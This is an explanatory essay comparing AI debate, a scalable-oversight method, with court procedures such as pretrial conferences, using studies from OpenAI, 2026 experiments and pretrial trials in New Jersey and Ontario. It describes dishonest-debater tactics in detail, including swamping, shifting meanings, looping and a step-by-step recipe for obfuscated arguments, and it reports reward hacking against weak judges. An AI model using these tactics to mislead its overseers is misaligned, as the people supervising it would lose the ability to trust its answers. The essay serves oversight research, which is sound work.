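# Court procedures for narrowing issues as models for AI debate

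## AI debate, its judge, and what a court calls an issue

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the field of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for the supervisor to check directly. Someone who cannot check a large program line by line may still be able to tell which of two experts makes the better argument about it.

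Courts have worked under much the same constraint for centuries. A court judge with no training in engineering may have to decide a case in which two engineers contradict each other. To make such decisions manageable, courts have developed procedures for identifying the few issues that will decide a case, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these procedures. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed AI debate, suggested that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth, and when they fail to, would help people design debates between machines.

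### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The debate judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum and depends only on who wins. Developers repeat this over many questions, typically with one model playing both sides, and training strengthens whatever behaviour won.

AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because an opponent would gain by exposing a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to test in each setting.

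"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge leans back towards him. All the possible points and replies form a tree too large to show anyone. The debate follows one branch of it, so other points, such as the beaches, are never discussed. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the line that serves it best, so the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

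Longer arguments need recursion. A debater breaks its argument into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to dispute in the next round. This repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide directly. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100, and also states how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, picks the one he thinks is false. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime. The judge has to check that each pair of half-counts adds up to the count it replaces, and then test one number instead of about 10^30.

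Complexity theory generalizes this. A judge limited to polynomial time who checks one proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and few questions split into halves that add up.

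The 2018 paper had one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. When the dishonest debater could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

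Irving and colleagues also note differences from litigation. A debater chooses which answer to defend, and both debaters may defend the same one, whereas a lawyer argues for the client who pays. If an opponent makes several points, a debater need refute only one to win. Without that rule, a debate could not stay on a single branch. But the rule works poorly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, no single one of which has to be right. For those, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

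### Whether debate helps the judge

The quality of a debate is limited by the quality of its judging. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) compares debate to an amplifier that would make a good judge better and a biased one worse. It also describes an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson chose the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next trial, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

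Earlier experiments found gains mostly where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Studies from 2026 remove that advantage, with mixed results.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) created 100 questions about ten technologies that most people know little about. Each question paired a true statement with a false one of similar length and detail. Participants picked one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (three turns each, at most 100 words a turn), and picked again. About half the participants started with a wrong general belief about the technology, for instance that reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed.

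Among the 92 people in the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Debate led 21% of them to switch from the false statement to the true one, and 4% to switch the other way. A comparison group of 80 questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was right. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

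The starting figure of 41.3% is below chance because the people with the wrong general belief chose the true statement only 20% of the time, which rose to 44% after the debate. The whole group's final figure is not far above chance, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points. So this is decent evidence that debate corrects mistakes, but rather weak evidence that a single person judges debates well. Pooling three people's votes gave a better result, 62.5%.

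Weaker models mostly did not gain from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger models already knew most of these facts. None of the questions needed a long chain of reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about cases in which a judge loses track of the argument.

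*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder material: 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the same judge heard only the proposer. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and did nothing in the other two.

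The pairings that gained had a critic better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairings, reviewers found that the judge had tested the solution itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31% once a critic had spoken, because it was summarising the critic's statements instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this pattern is no more than plausible. They also found that the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain and that later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

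Those studies use debate to get better verdicts from existing models, without training them further. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. A model trained against a judge without an opponent tends to learn which errors the judge misses, so its reward rises while its answers get worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

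### Swamping and obfuscated arguments

Two different troubles can defeat a debate judge, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

Swamping means giving the judge so many disputes, or so much material, that the judge misses the decisive point. For example, in a debate over whether a program is safe to install, one debater might find the line that deletes the user's files. The other then raises forty arguable complaints about naming, formatting and speed, and the judge runs out of time working through them.

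Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this in training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also prevented longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

People are open to similar pressure. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 participants each judge a debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side named the guilty suspect or an innocent one. No single device, including extra length,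 had a statistically clear effect on its own. The researchers had kept only those debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure covers only manipulation that had already worked on an AI.

An obfuscated argument is known to be wrong somewhere, but neither debater can feasibly find the wrong step. Suppose a debater defends the strength of a bridge design with three hundred linked estimates, and a test on a scale model shows that the conclusion is false. The opponent checks the estimates, finds each one reasonable, and cannot tell the judge which is mistaken. This can happen even when everything in the argument is relevant and the judge has unlimited time.

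*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, treats this as the main way a recursive debate can fail to match what a judge would conclude after seeing the entire tree. Recursion needs someone to choose the faulty branch, and nobody can do that in this case.

Limits on the length and number of arguments address the risk that a debater will swamp the judge. Obfuscated arguments need a different kind of rule, one that determines who loses when nobody can locate the flaw. Courts have had to write both kinds of rules.

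### Elements, dispositive issues and burdens

A court does not ask whether the claimant (in the United States, the plaintiff) has, on the whole, been badly treated. The law breaks each type of claim into elements, and the claimant must prove every one. Take a customer who slips on a wet floor in a shop and sues for negligence. In outline, American and English law both require four things:

- the shop owed the customer a duty of care;
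- it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care;
- the breach caused the fall;
- the customer suffered harm as a result.

The claimant wins only if all four answers are yes, so a single no is enough for the defendant to win. A debater defending a chain of subclaims is in the claimant's position, and its critic is in the defendant's.

An issue is dispositive if at least one possible answer to it would settle the whole case. Breach is dispositive here because if the shop took reasonable care, the claim fails and the court need not consider the injury. It is dispositive in only one direction, since a finding that the shop was careless leaves the other elements open.

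Under a stricter test, an issue passes only if changing its answer would change the outcome while everything else stays the same. If the customer can prove duty, causation and harm, breach passes because it decides the case. If the customer can't prove causation, breach fails the test because the customer loses either way. A party therefore needs to know how the other issues stand to tell which one decides its case, which is a good reason to get the undisputed ones agreed early.

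A plaintiff can also bring alternative claims. Suppose the customer sues both for negligence and under a statute that makes shops liable without fault. Proof that the shop took reasonable care then defeats the negligence claim but not the statutory one. The debate rule that a debater loses if any one point is refuted suits an argument whose steps all have to hold. If the points were independent reasons for the same conclusion, a debater who gave two sound reasons and one bad one would lose under that rule.

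A material fact is one that could change the outcome under the governing rule. How long the water lay on the floor is material, because a shop that had two minutes to notice a spill may well have been careful and a shop that had two hours probably was not. The manager's rudeness afterwards is immaterial. A material fact need not decide the case. The time is evidence on breach, but the court judge might weigh it against the shop's cleaning schedule. If a disputed fact is immaterial, the court can exclude the dispute without deciding who is right about it. A debate judge facing forty complaints about a program would need a similar test.

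The law also has rules for issues on which the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on an issue or lose it without a trial. If the customer has no witness, recording or document to suggest that the shop was careless, the court can end the case there. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the court judge is still undecided after all the evidence has been presented. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that each element is more likely true than not. If a cleaner says two minutes, the customer says two hours, and breach depends on which is right, the customer loses if the judge cannot choose between them. For some defences, such as the claimant's own carelessness, the defendant bears the burden.

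Debate protocols also contain such burdens. In the classic form, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. This puts the burden of finding the flaw on the critic, which gives the opponent a reason to offer an obfuscated argument.

### The stages of a lawsuit

Civil cases in the United States and England follow roughly the same order. The details vary between courts, some steps overlap, and most cases settle or otherwise end before trial.

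| Stage | What happens | Procedures that narrow the case |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings | The claimant sets out the facts and the claims. The defendant admits or denies each allegation and adds any defences. | Admissions remove points from dispute. In the English business courts the parties draw up a list of issues soon afterwards. |
| Exchange of evidence | Each side hands over relevant documents and discloses its witnesses and experts. American lawyers can also question witnesses under oath at this stage. | The parties can make a stipulation, a binding agreement that a fact is not in dispute. The US Tax Court compels them to try. Some courts cap the number of claims. |
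| Pretrial rulings | The court judge decides what needs a trial. | Summary judgment ends a claim, or part of one, when there is no real dispute over a material fact. A pretrial conference settles what remains. |
| Trial | Witnesses testify, the lawyers argue, and a court judge or jury decides. | In a split trial the court hears one issue first, in the hope that the answer will make the rest unnecessary. |

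Narrowing the issues at the pleading stage is cheap, but the parties know little about each other's evidence and have reason to deny whatever they can. By the pretrial stage they know far more, but they have already paid for most of the work that narrowing could have spared them.

The opening answers in the 2018 debate game correspond to pleadings, and the digit experiment suggests that holding a debater to its opening answer helps considerably. The game has no counterpart to the two middle stages. The debaters start arguing without first agreeing on which subclaims they both accept, and no one rules on which disputes could affect the result before the judge has to read them.

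## OpenAI's human debate experiments, 2019–2020

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in place of the machines. Free-form argument worked badly. Over the following year, the team added rules that made the debaters settle which point they disagreed about before the judge decided anything, which supplied part of what the 2018 game lacked. The work ended when the team found a dishonest tactic that none of the rules could prevent from succeeding.

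### Experts, lay judges and physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why they used human debaters. A physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers, and a model that knows more physics than its supervisors would have the same incentive. A debate format that gets honest answers from human experts might also work for training models, but there is little reason to trust a format with stronger debaters if it fails with people.

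Each debate had two debaters who understood the problem. One defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The judge knew much less physics than either. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that same weight. The team avoided questions that the debaters could answer only from observation. They had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies, for example, because videos showed what the spring does but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

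At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only one side's explanation. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably.

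Barnes and colleagues then set a higher target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes reading the debate and deciding. The researchers would run debates, look for a trick that let the dishonest debater win, write a rule against it, and try again.

### Evasion and misleading claims

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a definite answer. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges then lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

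Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that reading more closely would not have been enough. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the debaters can. The team therefore wanted rules that would draw on the debaters' knowledge.

Under the new rules, a debate ran in rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, each supporting a position with two to four claims in an argument of up to 250 characters. Each then had another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of that debater's own argument, or challenge it, which meant being willing to stake the debate on it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. When no challenged objection was left, or the debate reached its maximum number of rounds, the judge decided the last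 round, and its winner won the debate.

A conceded objection works much like an admission in the pleadings. The judge also took as true any claim that both debaters accepted, much as a court treats a stipulation. The team justified this rule by telling judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. That assumption was correct in the experiments, but two models in training might both be lying. Barnes and colleagues argued that the judge's behaviour in such cases would not change the best strategy, as long as honesty beat dishonesty whenever one side was honest. They were unsure how well this would work in training.

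The dishonest debater could still make claims that were each true but together suggested something false. An opponent who had to dispute one of the claims would then have no false one to pick. For instance, the shop sued by the customer who slipped might prove that it has a written cleaning policy and that a cleaner mopped at nine o'clock. Both could be true even if the floor was unsafe at noon.

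*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the remedy. Every round also included a meta-question about which answer was better, given everything the two sides had said in that round. The honest debater could make that question the subject of the next round and argue that the claims did not support the conclusion. The team also switched from asking whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers was better, because the truth of some sentences, such as "the king of France is bald", is open to argument.

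### Shifting meanings

Breaking an argument into pieces also made it easier for a dishonest debater to switch between meanings of a phrase. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the total displacement stays the same, and only the total determines whether water spills. The dishonest debater could say the phrase meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputed the increase, or the whole object if the honest debater disputed the spill. Honest debaters could not reliably explain this to a lay judge in a few words.

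The team addressed this by letting a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent. A developer can save a copy of a model when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The 2019 rules allowed 200 characters for the question and 200 for the answer, and a debater could ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any one of the replies. If a dishonest debater answers inconsistently, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Consistent answers fix one meaning, and the opponent can then attack whichever step is false under that meaning.

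American lawyers do something similar when they question witnesses under oath before trial and read the answers back if the story changes. A human witness, though, usually has some idea which answer would help. In the experiments, the questioning also took place outside the main debate, so it took the judge's time only when a debater quoted from it.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters approximated the cross-examination rule by telling each other in advance how they would answer. If an answer still surprised a debater, the debate went back to the point where the disputed term first appeared, and that debater could make different moves. This required good faith from the person playing the liar, so the experiments tested only a weakened form of cross-examination.

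Debaters could also argue about what the puzzle meant. To prevent this, the team appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and answered questions about the wording without seeing the debate.

### Looping, and paying to choose

The 2019 team had not decided who should choose the subclaim for the next round, so to be cautious they gave the choice to the dishonest debater. Choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals, which seems fairer, let a dishonest debater return to the same question every time its turn came up, so the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

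The solution was recursion payments, in which both debaters said at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next subclaim. If only one offered, that debater chose. If both offered, one was picked at random, and if neither did, the debate ended. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

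The judge's task also shrank. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes described judges who had five minutes to judge the final round.

| | Rules of late 2019 | Rules of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the next subclaim | The dishonest debater, from the challenged objections | A debater who paid, or one picked by chance if both offered |
| Cost of choosing | None | A small part of the score |
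| What the judge decided | The final round, with earlier rounds as context | The final round |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

A judge who wants to hear one issue first usually has to choose it knowing less about the case than the parties do. The OpenAI rules let the debaters make that choice but required them to give something up in return, which should work well if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

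The team also changed the scoring, because debaters often had to state probabilities. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim will turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater will look more accurate. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best on average by stating what they believe. The overconfident debater then loses heavily in the other two cases.

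### A recipe for an argument nobody can refute

The first sign of a problem came in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, Barnes argued that one jet goes further because of the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure falls where a fluid flows faster. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

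By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support your answer if the judge accepts it.
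3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

An example in formal logic shows how the error is spread out. Let F be the false conclusion and A any statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one.

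The debater then takes a new even-chance statement, B, and supports "A" with the two claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". The debater splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third statement, C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so someone who follows a random path through the argument has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

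The prime-counting debate between Alice and Bob can fail in a related way. Bob can identify a false count for half of a range only if he knows the true count. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but have to estimate over long ones. Suppose that both know the true total for one long range, and Alice overstates it by eight. She makes her estimate for each half about four too high, well within the error of estimation, so Bob has to guess which half to dispute. After three rounds, she is only about one too high. After several more, her figure for the range under discussion is probably correct, so Bob finds no error when they reach a range short enough to count.

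### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano's best-known example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two very large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself, and the honest debater says yes. A fast test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors, and the debater proves in two steps that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about composites.

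The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but reliably picking the false one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number, which is computationally hard. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake that nobody can locate.

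Taken literally, the first split is too easy. The number is the product of two primes, one smaller than its square root and one larger, so the honest debater always knows which claim to dispute. The difficulty begins when the dishonest debater splits the remaining range again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a cleaner version, in which the dishonest debater divides the whole range into many intervals at once and claims that none contains a prime factor. At most two of those claims are false, and the opponent can do no better than check them all.

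Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. An opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore decent evidence that the proof has none, whereas failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They were more worried about physics, where they could see no comparable difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

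### The argument trees

Barnes and Christiano drew dishonest arguments as trees for three of the physics puzzles, which involved an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node was a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the questions below it were supposed to establish the dishonest answer. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in an argument without checking every node. Nothing at the early branches indicated which half of the tree contained the flaw.

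Such arguments are hard to identify by their length, because honest arguments grew long too. One honest argument already had around 30 nodes when Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of it, and the largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was about 100% against 96%. Another had more than 20 nodes when they had reached the end of only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, and would have needed to go back and restructure that part of the argument.

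A lay judge will find it very hard to decide whether a step in an argument is 100% or 96% likely to be true. Suppose the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores better only if the judge thinks the step is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be that confident. Yet a disagreement this small is enough for the dishonest debater, because a 4% doubt about each of 30 necessary steps compounds into serious doubt about the whole argument.

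### Why the judge cannot tell them apart

When neither debater knows which step is wrong, they can only choose a subclaim at random. This hurts the honest debater, because the chosen step will almost certainly hold up. Structured rounds and cross-examination do not help much, because the dishonest debater may answer every question precisely and consistently.

Honest and dishonest cases look nearly the same to the judge. In both, one debater says that the chance of an error in a complicated argument is low enough to trust it, and the other says that there is probably an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct even if it is obfuscated.

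Letting the critic win without finding the flaw does not solve this problem, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long honest argument by claiming that it contains an error somewhere.

Readers of the 2020 post suggested two ways to deal with obfuscated arguments. One was to have both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. The other was to hold a debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. An expert who has solved many similar problems may well sense that an approach is needlessly messy, but it is hard to justify that sense to a layperson step by step.

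Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find an error. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

In complexity theory terms, cross-examination had seemed to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argued that with realistic debaters, debate is limited to a much smaller class called MA, which roughly covers problems whose proofs are short enough to write down and check with some use of randomness. The debaters might as well then write out their whole proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human judge check every line.

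### How solid the finding is

The logical construction and the factoring example show that obfuscated arguments are possible, but the evidence that people can readily construct them in ordinary language is much weaker. The debaters were a small group of researchers and contractors, and the tests were informal. Neither write-up gives an accuracy rate for the judges, so readers cannot tell how close the rules came to the 90% target or how much each rule helped. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest debater and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, but the December report contains no win rates.

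Barnes acknowledged to Filan in 2021 that the team had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments, found them convincing enough, and moved on. Barnes called the case "really not very solid" and hoped that someone else would test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Barnes added that even if people were bad at constructing obfuscated arguments, models trained to win debates might become good at it.

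Theorists have still taken the problem seriously. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major obstacle for earlier work on debate, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a protocol that reduces it for arguments that are stable enough.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented that protocol online, and Barnes replied that it did not solve the original examples. Barnes also doubted parts of the 2020 work, saying that the recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know and that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics. With more independent lines of evidence, they might have built arguments that did not depend on every step. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered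 to detect obfuscated arguments.

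## Pretrial conferences: the New Jersey experiment and the RAND study

Courts hold pretrial conferences, which have a similar aim to OpenAI's debate rules. Researchers have tested these conferences in controlled experiments on real lawsuits.

In a pretrial conference, the judge meets the lawyers for both sides to work out what they still dispute and get them to agree on the rest. A court in Detroit began requiring these meetings around 1930. The US federal courts adopted them in 1938 as Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

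*An Experimental Examination of Pretrial Conference Techniques* (Walker and Thibaut, 1970) reprints the original rule, which let the judge call in the lawyers to consider simplifying the issues, amending the pleadings, admitting facts and documents, and limiting the number of expert witnesses. The judge then had to write an order that recorded the agreements and limited the trial to the remaining issues. That order controlled the rest of the case unless the judge modified it at trial "to prevent manifest injustice". In the wet shop floor example, the shop might admit at the conference that it owed the customer a duty of care and that the floor was wet. The trial would then deal only with carelessness, causation and harm, and the shop could not easily argue later that the floor had been dry.

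The current text, in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 16*, also lets the judge eliminate frivolous claims, rule in advance on what evidence to admit, and cut repetitive evidence.

Judges have long disagreed about what the conference is for. Galanter's *The emergence of the judge as a mediator in civil cases* describes how the federal judiciary's leadership in 1944 called settlement a by-product of good trial preparation, while some state judges openly used the conference to push the parties to settle. Only trial preparation has a clear counterpart in AI debate. Litigants settle partly because both save money by avoiding a trial, but two debaters with a zero-sum reward have no reason to compromise, since one can gain only if the other loses.

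### Three thousand injury cases in New Jersey

New Jersey used to require a pretrial conference in every personal injury case, mainly to narrow the issues and encourage stipulations. Between 1960 and 1962, Maurice Rosenberg directed a Columbia University project that tested whether this worked. *Rosenberg*, Rabin's (1965) review of the resulting book, describes the design. Of about 3,000 cases, half stayed under the compulsory system. In the other half, the court held a conference only if at least one side asked for one, which happened about half the time.

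The researchers had planned to compare compulsory conferences with none. New Jersey's supreme court changed the plan, probably because refusing conferences to some litigants might have raised constitutional questions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making conferences compulsory when lawyers can already ask for one. It gives much weaker evidence about the effect of the conference itself, because lawyers in the second group chose whether to have one.

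Making pretrial conferences compulsory did not increase settlements or shorten trials, and it used more judge time in total. The average conference took 20 minutes of the judge's time, so the roughly 750 additional conferences under the compulsory system took about 250 hours. Judges did not recover this time through shorter or fewer trials. Rabin considered this finding "as unassailable as it is startling", since trial lengths and settlement rates are objective facts.

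Rosenberg also concluded that conferences made trials better, based on questionnaires that the judges and lawyers in each case filled out. The table gives the percentage of cases they rated well on each measure.

| | Compulsory conference | On request: all cases | On request: conference held | On request: no conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides well prepared | 85% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Theories clearly brought out | 94% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
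| Issues emerged clearly | 91% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| No evidence on extraneous or undisputed issues | 82% | 77% | 81% | 73% |
| No repetitive evidence | 82% | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| No essential evidence left out | 83% | 73% | 66% | 77% |

The first two columns give the experimental comparison, and the compulsory system scores 1 to 10 points higher in every row. Rabin accepted that, taken at face value, the figures showed a slightly higher proportion of good trials under the compulsory system, but doubted them for several reasons. The raters knew which cases had had a conference, so those who believed in conferences may have rated those cases too generously. Nobody had checked whether different observers would rate the same trial alike. And within the request group, cases without a conference did better than cases with one on four of the six measures.

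Rosenberg considered and rejected the obvious explanation for that last result, that lawyers asked for conferences in the harder cases. The two groups that had conferences differ by 17 points on whether essential evidence was missing. The conference alone can't explain this gap, since both groups had one, so the choice to ask for it, or the way people filled out the forms, must matter a good deal.

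The row on extraneous evidence is the most relevant to narrowing. Both groups with conferences scored above 80%, against 73% for the cases without them. The difference is consistent with conferences keeping trials to the disputed issues, although the raters' knowledge and the lawyers' choices weaken this evidence too. Even if the effect is real, it was too small to make trials measurably shorter.

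Rabin also complained that the study counted only the judges' time. Lawyers had to prepare for each conference and then wait in the courtroom for their turn, and defence lawyers typically charged insurers $75 for it. A procedure might therefore improve trials while making lawsuits too expensive for some people to bring. Rabin also suspected that injury cases were unlikely to show much benefit, since their issues may be hard to narrow. After the study, New Jersey stopped requiring conferences in car accident cases.

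The conferences themselves also varied. Galanter notes that most of the New Jersey judges mixed trial preparation with settlement talks. Rosenberg's team watched 105 conferences under 18 judges to find out which techniques worked, but could not link any technique to results.

### Settlement in Ontario, and in the laboratory

An experiment in Toronto gave a much more favourable result, but its conferences had a different purpose. For their interim report, *The Impact of Pretrial Conferences*, Stevenson, Watson and Weissman (1977) randomly assigned cases awaiting trial without a jury either to a conference or to none. The conference judge tried to bring about a settlement and told the lawyers how the trial would probably go. A different judge heard the case if it went to trial.

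| | Conference (81 cases) | No conference (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before or during trial | 86.4% | 68.8% |
| Went to trial | 22 cases | 40 cases |
| Average time in trial | 7.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Judge time on conferences | 43 hours | 0 |
| Total judge time | 201 hours | 298 hours |

Conferences cut total judge time by a third, almost entirely because fewer cases went to trial. Trials held after a conference were about as long as trials held without one, as in the New Jersey experiment.

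The higher settlement rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the time saving is less certain because a few long trials account for much of the total. Stevenson and colleagues also warn that conferences were new to this list of cases, and that the court had picked the four conference judges partly because they strongly supported the procedure. In New Jersey, by contrast, 49 judges ran the conferences and the procedure was already routine. Ontario now seems less committed to the idea, since Mondaq's *Pretrial Procedures and Trial Management Conferences* describes a reform that takes settlement bargaining out of routine pretrials to free judges' time.

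The Toronto conferences also changed who got money. Plaintiffs recovered something in 95% of the cases with a conference and 80% of those without. Among settled cases, the figures were 100% and 85%. Stevenson and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, the possible explanation that judges encouraged defendants to pay a little on very weak claims. In New Jersey, plaintiffs won equally often with and without a conference but recovered 20 to 30% more after one. These figures don't establish which outcomes were correct, but they show that a step meant to save time can affect the result, and a debate designer would want to check for that.

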